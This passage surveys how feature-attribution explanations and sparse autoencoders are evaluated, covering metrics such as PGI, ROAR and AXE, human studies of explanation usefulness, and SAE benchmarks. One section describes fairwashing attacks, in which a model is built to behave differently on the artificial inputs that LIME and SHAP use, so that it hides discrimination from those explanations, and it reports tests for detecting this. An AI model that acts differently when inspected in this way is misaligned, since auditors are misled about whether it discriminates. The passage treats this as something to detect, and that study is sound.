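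Even on one model, the measures can lead to different conclusions. For the logistic regression on German Credit, SHAP's rank correlation with the coefficients was −0.001, no better than chance, but all six methods had the same PGI of 0.026. Someone who looked only at PGI would conclude that the choice of method made no difference.

The stability scores produce yet another order. The main one, relative input stability, makes tiny changes to an input and finds the largest value of this ratio:

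relative change in the explanation ÷ relative change in the input

Two variants divide by the change in the model's output or in its internal activations. The benchmark reports the logarithm of each measure, and lower values are better. For logistic regression, the average across datasets was 1.95 for integrated gradients, 3.16 for the gradient and 3.37 for gradient times input. LIME, SHAP and SmoothGrad averaged between roughly 10 and 15, as did random attributions. LIME and SmoothGrad, which were among the best methods on PGI, were therefore among the worst on stability.

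Sampling error probably explains much of this. LIME, SHAP and SmoothGrad all use random samples, so their explanations can vary even when the input stays the same. The benchmark changes the input by random amounts with a standard deviation of only 0.00001. If sampling alone changes an explanation by 10% and the input changes by 0.001%, the ratio is 10,000, which has a natural logarithm of 9.2. SmoothGrad scored 9.69 on the synthetic dataset, even though the model was a logistic regression, whose slopes change smoothly. Using more samples would lower SmoothGrad's score without changing what the method measures.

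Stability also says nothing about faithfulness by itself. A method that gave every applicant the same scores would be perfectly stable.

To measure fairness, the benchmark compares the average scores of explanations for different groups, such as men and women. On Adult Income, gradient times input and SHAP had the most noticeable gaps in PGU. Such gaps can appear even when the explanations are equally good for both groups, because PGU also depends on how confident the model is. In a logistic regression, noise that shifts the log odds by 0.4 changes a predicted probability of 0.5 by about 0.10, but a probability of 0.95 by only about 0.02. PGU therefore tends to be lower for a group if the model is more confident about it.

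### Deletion and retraining

PGI uses small amounts of noise partly because larger changes create off-distribution inputs. If an evaluator sets an applicant's income to zero but leaves a large mortgage and twenty years of steady employment in place, the model's output may change only because such applicants rarely appear in loan records. Small noise reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because it changes each feature separately and can still produce an applicant with more accounts in good standing than accounts in total.

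ROAR, described in the first section, deals with this by retraining on the altered data, so that deleted features are no longer unfamiliar to the model. The researchers who introduced it in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) repeated each training run five times to average out random variation. They acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one that produced the attributions. They also say that if accuracy doesn't fall, either the removed pixels were uninformative or other pixels carried the same information.

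The second possibility is the redundancy problem that Zhou and colleagues raised, which can even give a false explanation a better ROAR score than a faithful one. Suppose x₁ matches the correct label in 90% of cases and x₂ matches it in 95%. The original model uses only x₁, perhaps because x₁ is easier to learn, and is 90% accurate. If the evaluator follows a faithful explanation and removes x₁, the new model learns to use x₂, and accuracy rises to 95%. If the evaluator follows a false explanation and removes x₂, accuracy stays at 90%. Lower accuracy after removal means a better ROAR score, so the false explanation scores better even though the original model ignored x₂.

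ROAR is therefore better at showing which features are useful for the task than which features a particular model uses. This difference matters for photographs because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied ROAR to small photographs. When integrated gradients, DeepSHAP or guided backpropagation determined which pixels to remove, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were gone. GradCAM and three other methods did find pixels whose removal reduced accuracy.

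The researchers suspected that GradCAM had an advantage because its maps are smooth. When they smoothed the maps from their own method, its results became similar to GradCAM's. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports more generally that simple, model-independent processing often improves scores on ROAR and its variant ROAD, because blurry maps score better on these tests. It also proves that attributions with less information about the model can get better ROAR scores. Blurry maps probably have an advantage because a network can estimate a single missing pixel from its neighbours, but not a whole missing patch.

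### Three principles and a new test

Rawal and colleagues argue that both coefficients and noise are poor standards. They propose three principles for any score of explanation quality:

- **Local contextualization:** The score shouldn't always prefer the same explanation for different inputs.
- **Model relativism:** The score shouldn't always prefer the same explanation for different models.
- **On-manifold evaluation:** The score for a real input shouldn't depend on how the model treats unrealistic inputs. ("Manifold" here means the region where real data lies.)

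Coefficients break the first principle because they are the same for every input. Rawal and colleagues argue that the usual measures of agreement break the second. A model with coefficients of 0.99 and 0.01 hardly uses its second feature, while a model with 0.99 and 0.98 uses both almost equally. The measures compare only order and sign, so an explanation gets the same rating for both models. This is a fair objection to those measures, but a benchmark could avoid it by comparing the sizes of the features' scores. It could avoid the first problem by multiplying each coefficient by the feature's value.

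One objection to PGI is that it may simply encode a preference for particular methods. If a benchmark defines faithfulness as how well attributions predict the model's response to a certain kind of noise, the best method fits a linear model to the responses to that noise. With Gaussian noise, that method is essentially LIME, and as the noise shrinks it becomes the gradient. Sampling versions of the input with features switched on or off leads to SHAP instead. The OpenXAI results fit this argument, since the gradient and LIME were among the best methods on PGI.

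Their alternative, AXE, asks whether the features an explanation ranks highest are enough to predict the model's output. For each input, it works as follows:

1. Take the n features with the largest attributions, ignoring their signs.
2. Using only these features, find the k most similar records in the dataset.
3. Predict the model's output for this input from its outputs for those records.
4. Check whether the prediction is right.

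The AXE score is the share of correct predictions. The test uses only real records, so it never runs the model on unrealistic inputs.

Rawal and colleagues illustrate AXE with data in four clusters, centred at (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). The model outputs 1 if x₁ is positive and 0 otherwise, so a good explanation of the point (2, 2) should rank x₁ first. Records with a similar x₁ come from the two clusters on the right, where the output is always 1, so an explanation that ranks x₁ first scores about 1. Records with a similar x₂ come from the two upper clusters, where the output is 1 in one and 0 in the other, so an explanation that ranks x₂ first scores about 0.5.

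PGI can't distinguish between the two explanations if its noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, because x₁ would have to move by 20 standard deviations to change the output. With a standard deviation of 2, the output changes about 16% of the time, but many of the altered points then fall in the empty space between clusters. PGI has more difficulty in this example than in OpenXAI because this model outputs only 0 or 1, whereas OpenXAI uses predicted probabilities, which usually change a little even when the decision doesn't.

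AXE can also score a single explanation. For the diabetes patient in the first section, with n = 4 and k = 5, it gave 0.4 to the gradient, 0.6 to LIME, 0.8 to integrated gradients and 1.0 to SHAP. A score of 0.8 means that four of the five most similar patients got the same prediction, so these scores rest on very few patients. AXE also ignores signs, and SHAP would still have scored 1.0 with every sign reversed. The scores therefore don't show whether the patient's weight raised the predicted risk, which is where SHAP and LIME disagreed.

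### Detecting manipulated explanations

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on models designed to hide discrimination. The models follow an attack by Slack and colleagues that exploits the unrealistic inputs LIME and SHAP create. The manipulated model bases its predictions on race or gender for real records, but on one or two harmless features, called foils, for those artificial inputs. The foils then appear in the explanations as the important features. Making a discriminatory model look fair in this way is called fairwashing.

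The researchers built ten such models from data on credit, criminal defendants and crime in different communities. For each model, they hand-wrote explanations that ranked either the protected feature or a foil first, then checked whether each measure gave the truthful explanation a higher score.

| Measure | Failures in ten models |
|---|---|
| AXE | 0 |
| PGI | 3 |
| PGU | 7 |

AXE scored truthful explanations between 0.955 and 1.000, and false ones between 0.68 and 0.77. PGI and PGU failed for much the same reason as LIME and SHAP: they change the input, which can trigger the model's hidden behaviour. In one of the models for criminal defendants, noise in the protected feature had an average effect of 0.006 and noise in the foil had an effect of 0.035.

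This is good evidence that a measure based on real records can resist an attack based on unrealistic ones. But the test was easy for AXE because, on real records, the models used a single feature. That feature alone predicted almost every output, and the foils predicted the output much less well. If the foil had been a close proxy for race, such as neighbourhood, AXE would have scored the false explanation almost as highly as the true one.

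### Features the model never uses

AXE takes as input only the records, the model's outputs for them, and the explanation, so it cannot check which features the model used. In the earlier example of the model f = x₁, suppose x₂ is an exact copy of x₁. The most similar records by x₂ are also the most similar by x₁, so an explanation that names only x₂ gets the same score as one that names only x₁.

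AXE can even prefer the unused feature. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1, and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of each other. A third feature, x₃, matches the model's output in 90% of records, whatever x₁ and x₂ are, but the model doesn't use it. With a large dataset and many neighbours, the AXE scores are as follows:

| Explanation's ranking | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | Average |
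|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ (true) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ (false) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.93 |

Neither x₁ nor x₂ predicts the output by itself, so the true ranking scores poorly at low n. The false ranking scores better even when the score is averaged over every n, which Rawal and colleagues recommend for those who don't want to choose a single value.

In a follow-up from January 2026, Rawal and colleagues apply their principles to a Rashomon set, a group of models that make similar predictions but may work differently inside. They reuse the results on fairwashing and restate model relativism for this case, saying that the score should favour different explanations for two models in the set if their internal mechanisms differ. They also say that models that differ only on unrealistic inputs should have the same explanation.

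AXE meets the second requirement, but it can meet the first only if the models' predictions differ on some real records. If one lender's model uses gender, another's uses a perfect proxy for it, and their decisions are identical, AXE gives any explanation the same score for both models. An auditor therefore can't rely on AXE to show whether a model takes gender as an input. Conditional Shapley values have the same limitation.

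### Soft deletion in language models

Deleting words from a text also creates off-distribution inputs, because the remaining words may not form a sentence. Two measures by Zhao and Shan, called Soft-NS and Soft-NC, use a gentler method. They treat each word's attribution, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as a probability. For sufficiency (Soft-NS), a word with a score of 0.9 has a 90% chance of staying in the input, and otherwise the test replaces its internal representation with zeros. For comprehensiveness (Soft-NC), the word has a 90% chance of being removed. The test then measures how far the model's probabilities for the next word have moved. If D is the distance they move and D₀ is the distance when every word is zero, then

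Soft-NS = max(0, D₀ − D) / D₀

and Soft-NC is D / D₀, with the important words removed instead of kept.

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found a flaw in this design. The expected number of words kept is the sum of the scores, so a method with generally higher scores keeps more of the text. The model's output then changes less and Soft-NS rises, even if the method's scores don't reflect which words matter.

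Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π. Suppose one method scores three words 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01. The second set is the square of the first, so both methods rank the words in the same order, but the first keeps 1.5 words on average and the second keeps 1.07. For a target of ½, α is 1 for the first method and ½ for the second, which makes the two sets of scores identical. Huang and Chan repeat this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

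The table shows Soft-NS before and after the correction for Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, on film reviews. The two score columns use different scales, so only the order within each column is meaningful. Value zeroing sets one word's representation to zero at a time and measures the effect. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with attention.

| Method | Words kept | Original | Corrected |
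|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.568 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.574 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.570 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

Random scores fell from second place to last, while value zeroing rose from last to second and attention from seventh to first. The original order had mostly reflected how many words each method kept. The evidence of a bias in Soft-NC is weaker, because random scores removed far more words than the other methods but had an original Soft-NC of 0.005, no better than most of them.

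Soft-NC also remained unreliable after the correction. Averaged over five datasets, random scores still beat three of the eight real methods on Llama and two on Mistral-7B, another open model. Soft-NC results are therefore weak evidence for any method that ranks near the random scores.

Grad-ELLM had the best average corrected Soft-NC on both models. However, its lead over DeepLIFT on Llama (0.919 to 0.887) came from one dataset of yes-or-no questions where all the values were unusually large. Without that dataset, its average is about 0.55, behind value zeroing and attention at 0.57 and about level with DeepLIFT. Huang and Chan also used these same measures to choose the number of network layers for Grad-ELLM separately for each dataset and model, which gave it an advantage over methods with default settings.

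The corrected measures still replace words with zeros, which Huang and Chan acknowledge may differ from anything in natural text. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid this by averaging over the tokens that could have stood in the same place. Their score for a token is

A = log [ P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with that token unknown) ]

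To get the lower probability, they try every token in the model's vocabulary in that position and average the response's probabilities, weighting each by the model's probability for that token given the rest of the prompt. Suppose the response has a probability of 0.8 with the original token and 0.2 with its only plausible alternative, and the two tokens are equally likely. The average is 0.5, so the score is log(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47.

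This keeps the inputs realistic, at least by the model's own estimate, but it brings back the problem of redundancy. If the rest of the prompt makes a token certain, the average includes only the original token and the score is zero, even if the model relies on that token to produce its response. Shilpika and colleagues tried the method on seven prompts and eight models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, which is too few to show how it compares with other methods on ordinary text.

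## Testing whether explanations help with a real task

A good faithfulness score doesn't show whether anyone can use the explanation. To find that out, researchers give people a job to do, usually one of these:

- **Predicting the model:** The person sees an input, often with an explanation, and guesses the model's output. Researchers call this forward simulation.
- **Finding a fault:** The person decides whether the model has a defect, such as relying on a hospital's stamp on X-rays.
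- **Making a decision:** The person uses the model's output to judge the case itself, such as whether a payment is fraudulent.

An explanation that helps with one task may not help with another. Suppose a fraud model classifies 80% of payments correctly, and its explanations let an analyst predict its output every time. An analyst who follows the model will still classify only 80% of payments correctly, with or without the explanations. To do better, the analyst has to recognise some of the cases in which the model is wrong.

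### Control conditions

Whether an explanation seems to help depends on what it is compared with. Suppose analysts judge 65% of payments correctly by themselves, 75% when they see the model's prediction, and 75% when they also see an explanation. Analysts who see both the prediction and the explanation do ten percentage points better than analysts with no AI, but no better than those who see only the prediction.

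*Fool Me Once?* (2024) tested whether explanations helped participants judge if a model's advice about a chest X-ray, such as "pneumonia", was right. Participants saw the advice alone (the prediction-only control), with a saliency map, with a written explanation, or with both.

People may do better with any extra material on the screen, perhaps because they look more carefully, and a prediction-only control can't rule this out. Fake explanations can test for it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Compared with no explanation, heatmaps from LIME raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (confidence interval 7 to 13), and heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7 (3 to 10). The intervals overlap, so LIME's choice of words may account for little of the gain.

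Fake explanations can also do harm. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested how well attribution maps helped 1,150 people understand image classifiers. People practised on 15 images and took a short test after every five, according to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025). They were worse at predicting the classifier with uninformative maps than with no maps. Comparing real maps only with fake ones would therefore have exaggerated the benefit of the real ones, whereas in the hotel experiment, comparing real explanations only with fake ones would have understated their benefit.

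### Predicting the model's output

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested whether people predict a model's output better when its explanations are more correct. They drew random, bumpy line graphs and added a peak or a valley to each at a random place. A simulated AI labelled each graph "A" if it had an added peak and "B" if it had an added valley, and a heatmap marked the place. The other bumps were about as large, so participants needed the heatmap to find the added one, but they still had to work out that the label depended on whether it was a peak or a valley.

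The researchers assigned 200 people to four groups that differed only in how much of the highlighted region overlapped the true one. Everyone practised on 20 graphs with feedback and then predicted the labels of 20 more without feedback, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Overlap | Average accuracy | People who could state the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
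| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Compared with perfect heatmaps, accuracy was 14.6 points lower at 70% overlap and 16.5 points lower at 55%. These are large effects, at 0.76 and 0.87 standard deviations. The comparison between 100% and 85% overlap was inconclusive, because the confidence interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. This is unfortunate for benchmark designers, because the overlap of competing attribution methods could plausibly differ by about as much as it did between these two conditions.

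Even with perfect heatmaps, only 23 of 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 graphs right, and only 12 of those 23 could state the rule. People's ratings of their own understanding were also a poor guide. In the group with perfect heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 37% in the group with 55% overlap.

Every group had heatmaps, so the study measures the effect of correctness, not the benefit of having an explanation. The displaced heatmaps could still have been useful in principle, despite the low scores. At 55% overlap, the highlight was only about 14 steps from its true position on a graph of 200 steps. A program that had learned this could probably still have found many of the peaks and valleys.

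Colin and colleagues tested attribution methods on real image classifiers and found that each method's usefulness varied widely between three scenarios. Baer and colleagues report that this experiment showed no clear link between faithfulness scores and people's accuracy, and that on some datasets people did worse with the more faithful explanations. But the attribution maps also differed in complexity and appearance, so faithfulness may not have caused the lower accuracy.

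### Trained agents in place of users

Human studies are slow and expensive, so most compare only a few methods. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, propose screening the candidates first with a machine-learning model, called an agent, that stands in for the user:

1. Choose a question, such as whether a model's training data contains a certain error.
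2. Build many examples of what a participant would see, each with the correct answer.
3. Train an agent on these examples, using a separate agent for each explanation method.
4. Test each agent on new examples and compare their accuracy.

One of their questions was whether a dataset contained redundant features. They drew many samples from Adult, a dataset of census records for predicting income, and gave about half of them two features that carried the same information. In the other samples, they replaced one of the two with random values. They trained an income model on each sample. The agent received 1,000 records with the model's predictions and explanations, and had to decide whether any features were redundant. The table shows its accuracy as the share of records with matching features rises. A generalized additive model (GAM) adds up a separate curve for each feature, so people can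 read its explanations directly from those curves.

| Agent sees | 10% of records | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 74.7% | 87.5% | 99.7% |
| GAM | 56.5% | 84.0% | 71.9% |
| LIME | 56.7% | 54.5% | 55.3% |
| Predictions only | 57.6% | 53.7% | 58.8% |

SHAP became more useful as the fault became more common, while LIME did no better than the predictions alone. The last two GAM figures have standard errors of about 25 points, so they show little. SHAP probably helped because models tend to spread importance across redundant features, which leaves a pattern in the scores. The agent evidently found no such pattern in LIME's scores, but those scores may still have described each income model accurately.

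Chen and colleagues tested people on two questions, with 20 people for each kind of explanation, but didn't test them on redundant features. In the missing-values task, the fault was that the average age had replaced the true age of some high earners. In the "what if" task, participants saw the height, length and price of a piece of furniture and judged whether a longer one would cost more.

| Shown | Missing values: agent | Missing values: people | "What if": agent | "What if": people |
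|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 100% | 67.4% | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| GAM | 100% | 64.4% | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| No explanation | 67.3% | 40.7% | 60.3% | 48.6% |

In both tasks, the methods that helped the agent most also helped people most. The best method depended on the question. LIME's scores are local slopes, which are what the "what if" question is about. SHAP compares a prediction with the average. If prices peak at a length of 10, a piece of length 11 may still cost more than average, so its length gets a positive SHAP score even though making the piece longer would lower the price.

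The human results are less precise than the agent's. On missing values, people without explanations did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. People with SHAP explanations scored 27 points higher than that group, but only 17 points above guessing.

The agent shows whether the material contains a learnable pattern that answers the question. If a capable agent can't find one, the explanation is a poor candidate for a human study, unless people could add knowledge that the agent lacks. A high score is weaker evidence that the explanation will help people, because they may not notice the pattern. In the "what if" task, the agent was almost always right with LIME, while people were right 69% of the time and differed greatly from one another.

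An agent's learning speed is weak evidence of how quickly people learn, because it depends on the type of model used. People had 15 practice questions. After 16 examples with LIME, a neural-network agent was 94.5% accurate, but an agent built from decision trees was only 48% accurate and needed 64 examples to become nearly perfect.

Agents also can't show how people will interpret the instructions. In a pilot study, Chen and colleagues told participants that a positive score meant that a measurement contributed to a high price. Many took this to mean that increasing the measurement would raise the price, and followed that rule instead of learning from feedback. The researchers shortened the definition for the main study. They also limited the task to two features, because people struggled with three or more.

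In *CoAX*, Lim (2026) tries to make simulated users behave more like people. Lim studied the strategies people use to predict an AI's decisions from tables of data, then built models of those strategies. These models matched people's answers better than standard machine-learning substitutes did.

Language models can also simulate the user. Guo and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B to judge whether a text classifier had been trained on toxic comments. They gave the model explanations from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the classifier's internal activations as a few active directions, or features, which researchers hope match concepts. Showing the top feature didn't improve its accuracy, and showing the top five improved it by 4 percentage points. The researchers estimated that the top three contained nearly all the useful information, so the simulated user missed much of it, though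 a person might miss more or less.

### Finding an unknown fault

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* reports a study of what happens when users don't already suspect a fault and so don't know to look for it in the explanations. The researchers asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some of the classifiers relied on a signal planted in the training images. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible signals of this kind.

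Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores (which measure how much an output depends on a user-defined concept), the most influential training images, or only the model's predictions. The table shows the median recommendation on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
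| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, no explanation led people to reject the faulty model, and with a warning only TCAV did. The researchers conclude that the methods were ineffective when the signal was unknown, which is fair if the aim is to keep a bad model out of use. But people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty model one point lower than the sound one, while people who saw only predictions rated the two equally. These explanations seem to have raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the model.

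A separate measurement may partly explain why SmoothGrad didn't help more. The researchers added a text tag to dog photographs and compared each SmoothGrad map with a map that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. The similarity was 0.76 for models that relied on the tag and 0.73 for models that ignored it, so even someone who knew to look for the tag would have had trouble telling the models apart.

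### Making better decisions

Most studies of AI-assisted decisions find little benefit from explanations. Guo and colleagues cite an analysis of 370 such studies. About half provided explanations, and these didn't significantly improve the quality of decisions.

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, studied whether explanations help people assess risk. The 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets on card fraud, credit, income and maternal health. They saw the model's risk score alone or with one of eight versions of Shapley values. The screen looked the same for every version, so any differences between versions came from the Shapley values. Participants decided whether each case was risky and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

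The table shows odds ratios for five of the versions. For accuracy and confidence, 1 means no change from seeing the risk score alone. For clarity, 1 is the average across all the explanations.

| Version of Shapley values | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Interventional | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Interventional, each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
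| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Counterfactual | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |

None of the eight versions reliably changed accuracy, but several made people more confident. The accuracy estimates are imprecise. The highest, an odds ratio of 1.19, has a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 1.7. If people were right 75% of the time without explanations, that interval would put their accuracy with explanations anywhere from 71% to 84%, so the study doesn't rule out a worthwhile benefit.

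Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a severe risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is a bad sign, but it isn't the same as automation bias. A direct test would check whether explanations made people follow the model more often when it was wrong.

In the same study, standard benchmark scores, including deletion and insertion, didn't predict which explanations people found clear or felt confident about. The zero baseline did best on deletion, but people found it the most confusing. This is good evidence that faithfulness scores can't replace asking people whether an explanation is clear. It is weaker evidence that the scores fail to predict usefulness, because confidence rose without any gain in accuracy, and a good explanation should sometimes lower confidence.

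The display may weaken the link further because it showed only the four features with the largest scores, out of 54 in the card-fraud dataset. A method could earn a higher faithfulness score than other methods by ranking the remaining 50 much better, but participants would not see the difference.

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested the effect of changing how explanations are displayed. Explicitly showing the model's output and the size and direction of each feature's effect improved people's comprehension by 0.68 standard deviations. It also made them slightly more likely to notice bias (0.22) and slightly less trusting (−0.26). The loss of trust was appropriate because the models were biased, so using trust to measure explanation quality would have favored the worse display.

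The task also limits how much an explanation can help. Guo and colleagues estimate this limit from how well an ideal decision-maker could do with the available information and how much of that information people's unaided decisions already reflect. They applied this method to an older experiment on judging whether product reviews were positive, in which explanations had changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. The explanations contained almost nothing useful that people hadn't already picked up from the text. In the hotel experiment, people were poor at spotting deception by themselves, so explanations had more room to help. Researchers could check this in advance by running a small pilot without explanations, although these two analyses came after the results were known.

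They also prove that an ideal decision-maker who already has the input and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from the two. Explanations can therefore help only because real people overlook things or can't process everything they see. The proof assumes a single fixed model. If the question is which of several models has a fault, an explanation can supply new information, because two models can give the same prediction for different reasons.

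### Usefulness as a standard

Guo and colleagues argue that researchers should value an explanation by how much it improves decisions. Under a stricter standard, an attribution method is worth using only if it finds something that simpler tools for the same job miss, however well it does on faithfulness benchmarks. For example, an engineer might learn as much by running the model on a test set and looking for what the failures have in common as by reading attribution maps. Attribution methods have had some successes. Scores for individual words have helped people write texts that fool a language classifier, although this took a lot of human effort and found only variations on existing texts.

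In direct comparisons, explanations have not clearly helped people more than simpler tools. In the hotel experiment, showing people two similar reviews raised accuracy by 8 percentage points (confidence interval 4 to 11), while LIME raised it by 10 (7 to 13), so the intervals overlap. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* cites a large study by Nguyen and colleagues in which attribution maps for images were no more effective than showing people similar training images.

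The main objection to judging explanations only by usefulness is that a useful explanation may be unfaithful. For example, a method could highlight the first word of a review whenever the model's output is positive and the last word whenever it is negative. Users would soon predict the output perfectly, but the highlights wouldn't show which words the model relied on. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents can't detect this, and advise researchers to check faithfulness separately. The random heatmaps in the hotel experiment were unfaithful but still helped.

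A faithful explanation can also be unhelpful. In the study by Baer and colleagues, more than half of the people who saw perfect heatmaps got no help from them. In such cases, a better display or more practice might help more than a better attribution method.

The purpose of an explanation determines which standard should come first. If a hospital wants fewer wrong diagnoses, it should compare how often doctors misdiagnose when they see the model's prediction with an explanation and when they see the prediction alone. If a lender has to tell an applicant why a model rejected them, the reason has to be true, even if it doesn't improve anyone's decision.

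## Comparing methods: do synthetic and real results agree?

When one explanation method scores higher than another, the difference may be due to chance, or the score may not measure what it is supposed to. Even a genuine difference on synthetic data may disappear on real data. Checking for these problems requires many scores for the same methods on both kinds of data, which few attribution benchmarks have. The best evidence comes from the neighbouring field of sparse autoencoder research, which has a suite of tests on real language models, a synthetic dataset with known answers, and a 2026 audit that uses both.

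### Features inside the model

A language model represents each token it reads as a long list of numbers, its activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites this list, x, as a sum of a few directions:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + b

The SAE learns the directions d and the constant b. Its encoder calculates the values z, most of which are zero for any one token, and its decoder holds the directions. Researchers call each direction, together with its value, a latent, and hope that each latent matches one concept, such as French text.

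The features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns can themselves be disputed, whereas with the pixels of a photograph only the scores are in dispute. For example, an SAE might have one latent for "French or Italian text" when the language model treats the two languages separately. That would be a fault even if no one used the latent to explain an output. But deciding whether one SAE is better than another raises the same problems as deciding between attribution methods.

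### SAEBench and SynthSAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, evaluated more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, trained on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. They used eight measures:

- **Reconstruction:** how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's approximation replaces its activations.
- **Automated interpretability:** how well a second language model can describe a latent and use the description to predict which texts activate it.
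- **Sparse probing:** how well a simple classifier can recognise a concept from one or a few latents.
- **Feature absorption:** whether a general latent, such as one for words starting with S, has gaps because more specific latents have taken over some of its cases.
- **RAVEL:** whether editing latents can change one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.
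- **Unlearning:** whether suppressing some latents removes knowledge of one subject and leaves other knowledge intact.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR):** whether removing a few latents stops a classifier of professions from relying on an irrelevant trait such as gender.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP):** whether removing the latents for one class harms the classifier for that class more than the classifiers for other classes.

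The Matryoshka design did best on five of the eight measures at the usual levels of sparsity. Its first few latents must reconstruct the activations without the rest, which makes the SAE more likely to keep latents for general concepts. It was worse at reconstruction than TopK and BatchTopK, two simpler designs that keep only the largest values. Its advantage on SCR also didn't appear on Pythia, the smaller of the two language models.

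*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activations from 16,384 known feature directions in a 768-dimensional space. About 34 features are active at a time, and some features are active far more often than others. Two thirds of all features form trees in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, as a "golden retriever" feature would require a "dog" feature. Because the true features are known, two scores can measure an SAE's quality directly. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs the SAE's directions with known ones and averages their similarity, and F1 measures whether each latent is active at the same times as its matching feature.

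Matryoshka SAEs again did best on both scores despite weak reconstruction. Their F1 peaked at about 0.88, while ordinary classifiers trained on the known answers averaged 0.97. Matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed their inputs best but recovered the features poorly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that SAEs trained on language models show the same patterns, and conclude that results on their benchmark transfer to real models.

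Results differ on another synthetic dataset. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 3,200 known features that were active independently of one another. When some features were much more common than others, Matryoshka, BatchTopK and another design, JumpReLU, each recovered only 7 to 9% of them, while TopK recovered 43%. Matryoshka probably lost its lead because the data had no hierarchy for its special training to exploit. SynthSAEBench sensibly includes a hierarchy, since earlier work had shown that real SAEs handle hierarchical concepts poorly, but this makes its agreement with SAEBench less surprising.

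### How large a gap has to be

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited five of SAEBench's measures and a later addition called sae-probes, a version of sparse probing with 113 classification tasks instead of 5 and better-tuned classifiers. Chanin first scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds, so any variation in a measure's score was noise.

If single scores have a standard deviation of s, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of s√2. Five runs give only a rough estimate of s, so the multiplier for 95% confidence is 2.776 instead of the usual 1.96:

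minimum reliable difference = 2.776 · √2 · s ≈ 3.93s

For TPP with 50 latents removed, s was 0.021, so the minimum gap is 0.083. If one SAE scores 0.12 and another 0.07 in single runs, the gap of 0.05 is too small to rank them, even though the first score is 70% higher.

| Measure | Average score | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
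| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

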